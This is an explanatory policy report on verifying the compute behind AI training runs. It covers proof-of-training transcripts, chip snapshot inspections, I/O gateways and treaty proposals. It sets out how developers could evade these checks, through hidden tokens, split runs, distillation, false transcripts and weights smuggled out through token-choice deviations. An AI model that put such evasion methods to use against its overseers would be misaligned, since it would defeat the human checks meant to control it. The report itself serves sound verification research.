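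Little of the system exists yet. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues measured the overhead of determinism by training a Llama model with 7 billion parameters on eight H100 GPUs. They also report that hashing added 1.6 to 3.3 percent in tests with the current code, so the lower figure in the budget assumes an improvement. They calculated the proving times by assuming that each GPU processes a million equations per second, which they say may be optimistic.

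They regard proving the gradient computation as the riskiest step. Kaizen, zkDL and VeriLoRA all prove it in finite-field arithmetic, but nobody has done so in native floating point for a full language model, even one with a million parameters. If that turned out to be impossible, the protocol would need a new design.

The design needs devices that monitor network traffic, but no new AI chips. In the stronger version, the auditor owns and installs these devices, which would have to hash at least 400 gigabits per second. The paper calls for an open hardware design that others can verify, but this has yet to be developed. The weaker version uses programmable network cards with signed software, so the auditor has to trust the cards' manufacturer. In both versions, someone still has to work out how the bytes on a cable correspond to the numbers in the training computation, and neither version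 monitors traffic between GPUs inside the same server.

The paper estimates that a working proof of concept is possible within about 36 months. It would cover only dense models during pre-training, the long first stage of training on general text. Mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token, would need extensions, as would reinforcement learning and training spread over several data centres. The design also lacks a proof of where the starting weights came from. A developer could therefore begin the declared run with weights it had already trained elsewhere, and every later proof would still be valid.

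## What an accepted transcript says about the compute of one run

A verifier who has accepted a transcript can calculate how much compute the declared training used, because the code determines the number of operations in each step and the data log gives the number of steps. To enforce a compute limit, a regulator also has to know that no other compute went into the model.

### Counting the operations

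Take a dense language model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. By the usual formula, training it takes

6 × 70 × 10⁹ × 15 × 10¹² = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

This is below 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold above which the EU's AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that tens of models would probably exceed this threshold within months, and that the European Commission had not committed to updating it.

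The verifier has to count a token every time the model trains on it. In one of the European Commission's examples, a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens and 1.5 × 10²³ FLOP. Counting the dataset only once would give less than 10²¹ FLOP.

Under the Commission's rules, an operation counts the same at any precision, so training the 70-billion-parameter model counts as 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP whether the developer used 4-byte or 1-byte numbers. Precision affects an estimate based on hardware, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. An H100 is about twice as fast with 1-byte numbers as with 2-byte ones, so a verifier who assumed the wrong format could be wrong by a factor of two.

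The verifier can also use the code to correct the formula where it fails. For a mixture-of-experts model, it can count only the weights that process each token. It can also add the computation for attention. If the 70-billion-parameter model has 80 layers, represents each token by 8,192 numbers and trains on texts of 8,192 tokens, attention adds about 8 percent. With texts 16 times as long, attention more than doubles the total.

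The chips may perform more operations than count under the rules. To save memory, developers often discard intermediate values and recompute them to calculate the gradient. Recomputing all of them adds about a third to the work, but the Commission does not count these extra operations.

### Three trillion undeclared tokens

Suppose the developer secretly trains on another 3 trillion tokens, 20 percent more than it declared. The true total is 7.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP, but the total calculated from the transcript is still 6.3 × 10²⁴. Checking the starting and final weights doesn't reveal the extra training, because both are genuine. The model also passes the memorization test, because it did train on all the declared data. The remaining checks that might detect the extra training are replaying parts of the run and measuring the lengths of the updates.

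What these show depends on where the extra tokens went. If the run has 10,000 segments, each contains 1.5 billion declared tokens.

| Segments with extra tokens | Extra tokens in each | Chance that 300 random replays include one |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.3 billion (20% more) | 100% |
| 100 | 30 billion (20 times the declared amount) | 95% |
| 1 | 3 trillion (2,000 times the declared amount) | 3% |

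If a developer puts all the extra tokens in one segment, that segment will probably not be replayed. But 2,000 segments' worth of training should move the weights much further than one segment normally does, unless the developer also lowers the learning rate.

If the developer spreads the tokens evenly, no update stands out and the verifier has to rely on replays. Choi and colleagues divide the reproduction error by the average length of the recorded and replayed updates. If the extra tokens make the recorded update 20 percent longer without changing its direction, the result is 0.2 / 1.1, or about 0.18, so the tolerance has to be smaller than that to catch them. The rule that Fang and colleagues tested against ownership forgeries, with α = 1, would accept the segment because it allows any error shorter than the updates.

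The developer could also make each batch 20 percent larger instead of adding steps. The updates would then keep roughly their normal length, and the error would depend on how much the extra examples changed the average gradient. A replay that must match exactly would still expose the change.

The developer's records of chip use might reveal the extra training. *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025) discusses comparing different measurements of the same run. At half their peak speed, H100 chips would need about 3.5 million chip-hours for the declared training and 4.2 million for the actual training. But a developer who reported 4.2 million chip-hours could make that figure consistent with the declared training by claiming that the chips ran at 42 percent of peak speed.

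Undeclared compute could take a model over the legal threshold. A developer who declared 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP and hid another 20 percent would have used 1.08 × 10²⁵. Comparing totals would also miss this if the comparison allowed the Commission's 30 percent margin of error, since the true total is only 20 percent above the declared one.

### From the starting weights to the deployed weights

The count is an upper bound only if the transcript covers everything that happened to the weights from their random initialization to their deployment. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could easily satisfy a careless verifier by declaring the finished weights as the starting weights and reporting no training, which would make the count zero.

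A subtler cheat is to report one long run as several short ones, claiming that each starts from fresh weights when each later run really continues from the one before. Three runs of 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP would each stay under the EU threshold, although the final model took 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes preventing this by requiring each run to start from weights that the verifier can regenerate from a seed.

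If a run starts from another trained model, the verifier also needs a transcript for that model and has to add the two compute counts. The Commission likewise includes the compute behind any weights that a developer uses as a starting point or merges into the model. Simple addition can count the same work twice. If a developer fine-tunes two copies of the 70-billion-parameter model with 10²³ FLOP each and then averages their weights, adding the total compute behind each copy gives 1.28 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The correct total is 6.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, because the copies share their pretraining, which should be counted only once.

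Companies that modify someone else's model often don't know how much compute went into it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that, under the EU's test, such a company takes on a provider's duties if the modification used more than a third of the original model's compute. If the company can't estimate the original model's compute, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ FLOP for any other. A transcript of the modification can show whether the company passed that threshold, but it doesn't put an upper bound on the resulting model's total compute.

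The next condition is that no training took place between checkpoints except the declared steps. The original protocol has a weakness here that more replays don't remove. If 300 random segments out of 10,000 all replay correctly, the verifier can be fairly confident that fewer than 100 segments are false. This supports a lower bound on the compute used, which is good evidence for an ownership claim. Even if 100 segments were false, the owner would still have done 99 percent of the declared work, or about 6.24 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The sample is much less useful for a compute limit, because a single false segment can hide any amount of computing, which leaves the verifier with no upper bound.

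A limit on the chips and time available to the developer would cap the compute of a run, but the verifier has to get that limit from hardware accounting. A limit on the length of updates wouldn't cap it, since training at a low learning rate can use a great deal of compute without moving the weights far.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* defines a stricter goal, proof-of-training-transcript. The cheater has the true transcript and wants the verifier to accept one that differs from it by more than a set number of training examples or a set amount in its settings. The verifier must be able to finish its check within time J, and no cheater may be able to produce an acceptable false transcript in less than time F, which can be longer than the original training took.

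Such a protocol could give an upper bound with a definite margin. If every transcript that omitted more than 150 billion tokens failed, the developer of the 70-billion-parameter model could hide at most 6.3 × 10²² FLOP, or 1 percent of the declared total. Nobody has proved that an efficient protocol meets this standard. According to the paper, the verifier does have one advantage, because the developer has to commit to a transcript before knowing how the verifier will test it. Verifiers could collect secret tests, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps some of its methods for detecting nuclear activity secret.

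Finally, the weights in use must be the weights at the end of the transcript. Choi and colleagues' combined protocol first checks that the last checkpoint matches the claimed final weights, but the developer could then continue training and deploy the result. Comparing hashes of the claimed and deployed weights would reveal the extra training if deployment involved no other changes. But developers often round the weights to fewer digits to make the model run faster, which also changes the hash. The verifier can apply the same rounding to the claimed weights and check that the result matches the deployed weights exactly. Accepting an approximate match instead would be risky, because a short period of fine-tuning may change the weights less than rounding does.

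If a model is available only over the internet, outsiders never see which weights it uses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes enclosing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that monitors its work. The second processor could sign a receipt showing that a deployed model was one whose training a verifier had already checked.

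### Compute that enters through the data

A transcript can meet all these conditions and still leave out much of the computing behind a model. Developers often train a model on text that another model wrote, and in the transcript this text looks like any other data. Training a smaller or newer model to imitate another is called distillation, and the model being imitated is called the teacher.

The Commission's rules of July 2025 define training compute in two ways. For most general-purpose models, they count only the compute that directly contributes to updating the weights. To decide whether a model has systemic risk, the developer adds up the compute used in a wider range of activities that improve the model's capabilities. The table shows how the wider definition treats the main cases, and what a verifier would need in order to include each one in a transcript.

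| Source of compute | Does it count in the EU? | What the verifier would need |
|---|---|---|
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes | Generating model, prompts, seeds and all outputs |
| Generating publicly available synthetic data | No | Often impossible to trace |
| Training a teacher for distillation | No | The teacher's own transcript |
| Training a reward model | No | The reward model's own transcript |
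| Failed experiments that only taught the researchers something | No | A record of every experiment |

These rules greatly affect the total. Suppose a teacher model with 400 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, generates 1 trillion of the training tokens for the 70-billion-parameter model. Generating a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so the teacher uses 8 × 10²³ FLOP to generate the text. This raises the smaller model's total to 7.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, still under the threshold. The total excludes the 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP used to train the teacher, which is almost six times the compute used to train the smaller model.

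If the developer keeps only one in ten of the teacher's texts, the teacher has to generate 10 trillion tokens. This takes 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP and brings the total to 1.43 × 10²⁵, above the threshold. But if the developer publishes the synthetic data, it no longer has to count the compute used to generate it, and the total falls back to 6.3 × 10²⁴ even though the model is the same. The Commission exempts public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public text.

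A verifier could include private synthetic data by treating its generation as part of the run. The developer would commit to the teacher model's weights, the prompts and the random seeds, and the verifier would check a sample of the generated texts. If the developer trained the teacher and kept a transcript, the teacher's training could be checked in the ordinary way. A developer that bought text from another company would need that company's cooperation.

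Petrie and colleagues propose counting all the computing that contributed to a result. Each monitoring processor would attach a receipt to the data it sends on, stating how many operations went into producing that data. Tracing the receipts back to the random starting weights would give an upper bound on the model's compute, and the developer could prove that the total was below a given threshold without revealing the exact figure. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that it is still an open problem that somebody could hide compute by presenting its output as training data.

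*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), a companion report, suggests two defences. An auditor could inspect samples of the incoming data, check that people had produced them and approve the dataset's hash. Alternatively, the system could accept only data whose hash an auditor had seen some months earlier. If each run were limited to 10²⁶ FLOP and the delay were three months, a developer would need more than two years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP by carrying results from one run into the next. The delay would also slow honest developers who wanted to train on recent data.

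The companion report also counts each chip's work separately, so that work reaching a model by two routes counts only once. But according to the report, the total may leave out work on data that a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts to generate reasoning texts. The Commission counts such discarded samples, so the hardware total could be lower than the legal one.

### Experiments and discarded runs

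Before a large run, developers try out settings and methods in smaller ones. They may also abandon a large run, or train several versions and keep the best. The final model's transcript doesn't record these attempts. Choi and colleagues let the developer add a 32-bit number it chooses to the hash that produces the seed, so that it can run several experiments on the same dataset. This allows about 4 billion different seeds, and the verifier doesn't learn how many the developer tried.

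If a developer trained eight versions of the 70-billion-parameter model and released the best, the training would take about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP in total, but the released model's transcript would correctly show 6.3 × 10²⁴. Whether the other seven runs should count toward the limit depends on the limit's purpose. They didn't contribute directly to the released weights, but training eight models and picking the best uses more compute to get a better model.

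Few public figures show how much compute goes into such work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites Barnett's analysis of the algorithmic improvements in two language models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Researchers had developed about half of these improvements with less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide, or about 10²¹ FLOP. At that scale, a hundred experiments would add only 1.6 percent to the 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of the example. But Scher also notes that many ideas that work in small experiments fail at larger scale, so researchers need much bigger runs to confirm them.

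Scher's proposals concern an international agreement that would restrict some AI research directly, so an experiment could violate it even if it added almost nothing to a model's compute. Scher thinks clusters of eight chips are effectively undetectable, and suggests other measures, such as having inspectors review research plans in advance.

A developer could make a transcript for every experiment and every abandoned run, and the verifier could add their compute to the total. For experiments of 10²¹ FLOP, the paperwork might be a bigger burden than the computing. The verifier would also have to check that no runs were missing, which it can't do from the transcripts alone.

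### Replaying reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning is part of the chain because it changes the weights. Its transcript must contain what a pretraining transcript does, and also the prompts, the model's answers to them (called rollouts) and the scores that a program or a separate reward model gave these answers.

Generating a rollout takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains on only one rollout in four, it uses 8 FLOP per parameter on generation for every token it trains on. A transcript that listed only the rollouts used in training, and counted only the training on them, would miss 8 of every 14 operations, or 57 percent. Scoring the rollouts with a reward model adds to the missed compute. The Commission's annex doesn't mention rollouts, but its rule on private synthetic data suggests that generating them should count,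 including the ones the developer throws away.

The developer can commit to each set of rollouts only after the model has generated them, and by then the developer knows the current weights. A cheating developer could therefore search for texts whose gradients move the weights in a convenient direction and present them as rollouts. Deriving a new seed from each set, as for data added partway through training, would fix only the order of the texts. The verifier would still need evidence that the model had generated them.

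A replay would therefore need these steps:

1. The verifier loads the checkpoint, the prompts and the random seed.
2. It checks that the model would have written the recorded rollouts.
3. It repeats the scoring.
4. It trains on the recorded rollouts and scores, then compares the weights with the next checkpoint.

Pretraining needs only the first and last steps, with training data in place of prompts. Numerical noise makes the second step difficult. To choose each token, the model computes a probability for every candidate, and a random number decides between them. Suppose the developer's chip picks "yes" for any random number below 0.4000, while the verifier's chip picks it for any number below 0.3999. If the number is 0.39995, the two chips choose different tokens, and the rest of the answer may be completely different.

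The verifier can avoid this by giving the model the recorded answer instead of having it write a new one. The verifier then checks, token by token, whether the random number should have led to the recorded choice, and allows a mismatch only where the number falls very close to a boundary. This is faster than writing the answer again because the model can process all the tokens of a finished text at once. Some developers write rollouts on separate chips while training continues, so their transcripts would have to record which version of the weights wrote each answer.

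A verifier can repeat the scoring only for some tasks. It can rerun a program that tests code, or a reward model if it has the weights. But it can't expect identical scores if people judge the same answers again, and it can't recreate a website as it was when the model accessed it during training. In those cases it has to accept the recorded responses as outside data, which a developer could use to bring in another model's work.

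Discarded rollouts are harder to count than discarded pretraining data, because the developer creates them during the run and the transcript can be valid without them. One possible remedy is to number the rollouts and derive each one's random numbers from the seed and its number. If the transcript contained rollouts 3, 17 and 42, the verifier could count the 39 missing rollouts before 42 as computed too. The developer could still generate rollouts from many seeds and report only those from the best one, unless the verifier or a public source supplied a new random number for each round. The developer would need that number before starting each round, so a long run might depend on an outside source thousands of times.

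## Whether transcripts can bound a developer's total training compute

A developer could prove every step of one training run and still have trained a second model on other chips, or on the same chips a month later. Adding up the compute in the transcripts it hands over therefore gives only a lower bound on its total training compute. For an upper bound, the verifier needs evidence that no run is missing. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* recommends that companies publish hashed transcripts of their large runs to show that the method works, but concedes that this wouldn't prove they hadn't also trained undisclosed models.

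### Making the chips keep a record

The same paper sets out a way to find undeclared runs. The chips log traces of whatever they are training, and the developer has to account for each trace with a transcript:

1. At random moments, the chip's firmware (its built-in control software) briefly stops the work and copies the weights in the chip's memory to ordinary storage. It hashes this snapshot and keeps the hash where only the firmware can write, or sends it to a server that the verifier trusts.
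2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run. At intervals it reports the hashes from its chips, with a hashed transcript for each.
3. The verifier picks chips at random from a directory and inspects them. The inspector checks the serial number, reads the logged hashes and looks for signs of tampering.
4. For each hash, the developer loads the snapshot and the transcript into a small cluster that both sides trust and that has no outside connection. The cluster replays selected segments and checks that they lead to the snapshot's weights.
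5. If the transcript passes, the verifier uses it to check whether the run broke any rule, such as a compute limit.

The snapshots must be taken at random times because a developer who knew the schedule could load harmless weights just before each one. The firmware can also log a hash of the data and settings before training starts. The developer then has to commit to a transcript before knowing what weights the snapshots will contain, so it can't prepare a false transcript that leads to those weights.

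Developers spread a large model over many chips, so each snapshot holds only a fragment of the weights. The fragment doesn't show how big the model was or how long the developer had trained it. The developer therefore needs a transcript for every run whose weights appear on an inspected chip, even small runs.

A developer with a secret run could leave its hashes unexplained, which would reveal the run, or invent a transcript that fits them. Whether an invented transcript could escape detection is the unsolved proof-of-training-transcript problem from the previous section. The developer could also tamper with the chips. Someone with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's security features, but most such attacks leave damage that is hard to hide, so the framework relies on inspectors rather than just having the chips report over a network.

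### How many chips to inspect

A single snapshot from a forbidden run is enough to expose it. In one of the paper's examples, a run of 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP uses H100 chips that each perform 10¹⁵ FLOP per second. It needs about 1.47 million chip-days, or 4,030 chips for a year. If the developer owns 100,000 chips, a randomly chosen chip took part with a probability of 4.03 percent. At an average of one snapshot every ten days, the chance that a chip logged at least one in a month is 1 − e⁻³, or 95 percent. Each inspection therefore finds incriminating weights with a probability of about 3.8 percent, and n inspections find them with probability

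1 − (1 − 0.038)ⁿ.

About 60 inspections spread over the year give a 90 percent chance of catching the run. In general, a run of H FLOP that lasts T days occupies a share H / (a × T × C) of the chips, where a is the number of FLOP each chip performs per day and C is the number of chips. The verifier needs fewer inspections to catch a larger run.

| Size of run | Inspections a year, 100,000 chips | Inspections a year, 10 million chips |
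|---|---|---|
| 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP | 24,300 | 2.43 million |
| 2.56 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| 9.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 771 | 77,200 |
| 1.27 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 60 | 6,020 |

These figures guarantee the stated chance of detection only for runs that use at least twice the limit. A snapshot from before a run reaches the limit doesn't prove a violation, because the developer might have stopped training there, so the calculation counts only later snapshots. A verifier who wants the same chance of detection for every run above the limit has to do the calculation with half the limit, which roughly doubles the number of inspections.

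The developer gains little by changing how many chips it uses. If it uses a quarter of the chips for four times as long, each inspection is less likely to hit one of them, but the verifier gets four times as many rounds of inspections. According to the paper's calculations, this lowers the chance of detection by less than 5 percent. If the developer uses more chips for a shorter time, some of them will log no snapshot. But the expected total number of snapshots stays the same, and they are spread over more chips, so the chance of detection doesn't fall.

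Several companies could also pool their chips, perhaps on a government's orders, so that each contributes only a small share. An international verifier would then have to treat all the world's chips as one stock. For a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP among 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, the paper estimates 232,000 inspections a year. At 1,000 inspections per person, that would take 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency had 280 in 2021. The stock of chips has grown since the paper's estimate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a comparison of ways to enforce AI agreements, cites the research group Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million frontier AI chips. That many chips would require about twice as many inspectors.

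### The list of chips

The sampling works only for chips the verifier knows about. The framework therefore assumes an international directory that records the owner of every data-centre AI chip. Monitoring would begin at the factories able to make suitable chips, of which there were fewer than two dozen in 2023. It would follow each chip through packaging and sale, and if a chip went missing, the last recorded holder would be responsible for it. The inspections also test the directory, because an owner who has secretly resold a chip can't show inspectors one with the right serial number.

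A directory that starts at the factory leaves out chips that buyers already have. In 2023 the paper estimated that there were hundreds of thousands of these, that many lacked the necessary security features, and that some might be impossible to locate. The number is now much larger. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to an owning company. Epoch AI attributed another 1.1 million to China, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller known companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner.

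Even among listed chips, some may go unlogged. Owners also use these chips for other heavy computing, such as climate models, which the firmware cannot easily distinguish from training. Until it can, some chips would have to run without the logging firmware, and the guarantee would cover only the chips that the developer agrees to have monitored.

### Adding up a cluster's work

A verifier could also work from the total. It would estimate how much computing all the chips did, subtract the declared work and ask about the remainder. The following numbers are only an illustration. A developer has 100,000 chips with a peak speed of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, which run for 90 days at an average of 40 percent of that speed. Together they perform

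100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.40 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

Suppose the developer's transcripts and other records account for 90 percent of this compute. The other 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP might have gone to crashed jobs and small experiments, or to a secret training run.

However, the verifier doesn't know the 40 percent figure exactly. An error of five percentage points changes the total by 3.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which is more than the remainder. As with a single run, a developer could explain away the remainder by claiming a lower speed, in this case 36 percent of peak.

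The remainder is about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval and monitoring for those above 10²² FLOP. The remainder is 31 times the treaty's 10²⁴ FLOP limit. To keep the uncertainty in the example below 10²⁵ FLOP, the verifier would need to know the chips' average speed, as a percentage of peak, to within 1.3 percentage points, or to within 0.13 points to keep it below 10²⁴ FLOP.

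The accounting does give a loose upper bound on undeclared work. If the chips ran at no more than 45 percent of peak speed, they performed at most 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the undeclared work can't exceed 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP.

Baker and colleagues suggest narrowing the estimate with power meters and other sensors in the data centre. The verifier would have to predict how fast a declared workload should run on a given cluster and how much power it should draw, which they list as an open research problem. It would need to predict the best achievable speed, because a developer could deliberately make its declared code inefficient to make the workload seem to fill the available time.

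Snapshots would work better than totals in this example. If the remainder was one secret run on 10,000 of the chips for the full 90 days, a tenth of the chips would hold its weights. 23 inspections would then have a 90 percent chance of finding a snapshot from the second half of the run. The verifier wouldn't need to know how fast the chips had run.

A verifier can also use random snapshots to bound the total amount of undeclared training. Each snapshot shows what one chip was doing at one moment, so the arithmetic is the same as for replaying random segments. If the developer can explain 300 randomly chosen snapshots, the verifier can be fairly confident that undeclared training took less than 1 percent of the chips' time. In the example, that is about 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the average speed, or 7.8 × 10²⁴ if the undeclared training ran at full speed. Both are below the EU threshold. To lower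 the bound to 10²⁴ FLOP at the average speed, the verifier would need about 930 snapshots. So transcripts can bound a developer's total compute only if every chip is on the list and logs its work, and the developer can't forge an explanation for a snapshot.

### Receipts from every chip

The receipts that Petrie and colleagues propose would record how many operations each chip performed, so the verifier wouldn't have to estimate the chips' speed. The developer could also combine the receipts for every workload in its data centres to show that together they account for the full capacity and that none contributed to a run above the limit. The monitoring processor beside each chip could confirm when the chip was idle, so the developer couldn't pass off secret work as idle time.

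The processor needs its own evidence of what the chip did. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that it recompute a random part of each result and compare the values. A full log of the operations would take about 10 kilobytes per second for each chip. For 100,000 chips, that is 1 gigabyte per second, or about 7,800 terabytes in 90 days, so each processor would keep a running tally instead of the full log. The processors also have to encrypt and sign the data sent between chips, or the developer could alter a receipt on the way. The paper estimates that doing this for the fast links between H100s would take computing equal to about 3 percent of the chip's capacity.

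In 2025 the receipts were only a design. Nvidia's H100 could already encrypt data and prove which software it was running, but only for workloads on a single chip. Petrie and colleagues call their mechanisms rough sketches and aren't sure all of them are practical. They expect early versions to still need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of who owns the chips and where they are.

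### Recording everything that enters and leaves

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, leave the chips alone and monitor the cables between the data centre and the outside world. They want to make it infeasible for a developer to get the results of secret work out of the building:

1. A gateway device on the cables overwrites the parts of each data packet in which a developer could hide a message, such as freely chosen port numbers. It releases the packets on a fixed schedule, because their timing could also carry a message.
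2. The device hashes the packets' contents and sends the hashes to the verifier. The developer stores the contents.
3. Later the verifier picks some of the hashes. The developer takes the stored inputs and outputs to a secure facility and repeats the computation there, and the result must match the hash.

Neither side has to trust the other's equipment. Optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre, let the developer confirm that the verifier receives only hashes. The random values that overwrite the packet fields come from a protocol that both sides contribute to, so neither can choose them.

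If one in a thousand records is false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of catching at least one false record. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that, in the worst case, a developer using a cluster of 100,000 GPUs at full capacity to answer users' requests would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million. They expect sensible data management to cut this by several orders of magnitude.

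A developer needs few false records to smuggle out a single model. A one-terabyte model would make up less than a millionth of that year's traffic, so 3,200 checks would have only about a 0.25 percent chance of hitting one of its records. The verifier would need about 870,000 checks for an even chance of hitting one.

The developer could also hide the weights in answers that look genuine. Because of numerical noise, a replay has to tolerate small deviations in which words the model picks, and the developer could encode the weights in those deviations. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this leaks about 0.1 bits per token. For 200,000 GPUs working at full capacity, that is 40 megabits per second, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Exact replay would close this channel, and Cankaya and colleagues point to recent software that gives identical results on identical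 hardware.

The gateway doesn't stop a secret run from taking place inside the data centre. Cankaya and colleagues suggest detecting the run itself with further taps on the links between the chips, but they leave this to later work. Their calculations concern clusters that serve finished models, whereas a training cluster's main product is a file of weights. The developer would need a transcript to explain where that file came from.

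Cankaya and colleagues have a design and a software simulation but no hardware. The simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical data-centre link carries 100 gigabits, about 2,500 times as much. They think a small team could build a demonstration device in a few months.

### Telling inference from training

Developers also use many of their chips for inference, which means running finished models for users. If a verifier could identify the chips used only for inference, it would have less computing left to explain. Inference doesn't change a model's weights, whereas training changes them at every step, so the verifier could check that all the snapshots from a chip match a known model.

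Other signs don't require access to the weights. *Technical Options* mentions power use, memory use, the number of chips and their pattern of communication. Training a large model involves far more traffic between chips than inference does, and some proposals would limit the speed of the links between chips so that those meant for inference can't take part in a large training run.

Software that classifies workloads by such signs will make mistakes. A developer that can test it freely could keep changing a forbidden workload until the software classifies it as allowed, though the changes might make training less efficient. Keeping the rules secret would make this harder, but they are difficult to keep secret from a state, and treaty members who want to inspect the method may not accept secrecy. The verifier could also keep old logs and rescan them whenever the software improves, so a developer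 could never be sure that an undetected violation would stay hidden.

Reinforcement learning makes training harder to distinguish from inference, because generating answers, which is inference, can take more than half of a run's compute. Software that monitored only the chips' activity might classify that part as harmless.

In 2025, *Technical Options* still listed the basic work of distinguishing permitted workloads from forbidden ones as undone. That work includes collecting examples of both, building classifiers from them and letting attackers try to fool the classifiers. Scher and colleagues nevertheless make this distinction the starting point for monitoring chips under their treaty. They would give inspectors continuous physical access until tamper-resistant mechanisms on the chips can do the monitoring.

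### Proofs of training in proposed agreements

Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals for international agreements or ways to verify them. The table shows how many proposals include each measure.

| Measure | Proposals, out of eight |
|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 |
| Register of chip locations | 7 |
| Inspections at short notice | 6 |
| Cryptographic proof of training | 4 |
| Switches that disable chips | 4 |
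| Re-running declared workloads | 3 |
| Moving chips into monitored facilities | 1 |

Five of the eight proposals include proof of training, re-running or both. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the snapshot framework as an example of each, so the categories overlap. That framework relies on replay in a trusted cluster, and *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* dismisses zero-knowledge proofs as too inefficient for long training runs. The four proposals in the cryptographic row may therefore refer to quite different methods.

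The snapshot framework cannot work without proofs of training, because the verifier cannot interpret a hash from a chip without the transcript behind it. Baker and colleagues also give proofs a large role, but as one of several safeguards. Their six layers of verification are security features on the chips, taps on the network, external sensors, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence agencies' work. Proof-of-learning belongs to the sensor layer, where the verifier replays the declared work to confirm it and uses the sensors to check whether it adds up to the expected total. Baker and colleagues think that each layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself.

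They also say that the technical layers can probably be circumvented until research makes substantial progress. One unsolved problem they list is detecting code and data designed to fool a partial replay, as the forgeries in earlier sections do. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need no new technology, so governments could start with them, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

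Koopmanschap and Barten would rely more on physical control. In the arrangement they consider technically sufficient, every AI chip sits in a monitored facility with inspectors, cameras and sensors. Re-running declared workloads is one of the checks, but if doubts remain, the inspectors can have the power cut. Cutting the power doesn't depend on detecting forgeries, since a chip without power can't train anything. Koopmanschap and Barten value proofs of training mainly because the proofs could make a shutdown unnecessary. Governments may be more willing to sign if permitted work can continue and monitoring costs less.

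The treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues takes the physical approach furthest. It bans keeping more than the equivalent of 16 H100s together outside monitored facilities. At 40 percent of peak speed, 16 H100s would take about five years to reach the banned level of 10²⁴ FLOP, but only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, above which a run needs approval. A developer could also connect several such clusters over the internet. Scher mentions that an agreement might have to ban research on decentralised training, because progress in it would undermine verification.

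Much of the disagreement comes from what each agreement would permit. If a treaty stops nearly all large training runs, inspectors mostly have to confirm that chips are off or are serving existing models, and they need few transcripts. If a treaty lets developers keep training large models under a compute limit or with restrictions on data, the verifier also needs some proof of the training itself, because an inspector in the building can't see what data a run uses or how far it has got. The overhead of verification matters too. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* argues that developers would accept an overhead of 1 percent much more readily than one of 20 percent, and cites arms control research suggesting that very strict verification can make countries less likely to comply.

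Hidden chips are a problem for both approaches. Koopmanschap and Barten expect the search for them to be the first part of an agreement to fail, because dangerous models may need less computing in future and small facilities look like ordinary buildings. They report that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100s, but might miss smaller ones. At 40 percent of peak speed, 10,000 H100s perform 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 days, as much as the unexplained remainder in the example above.
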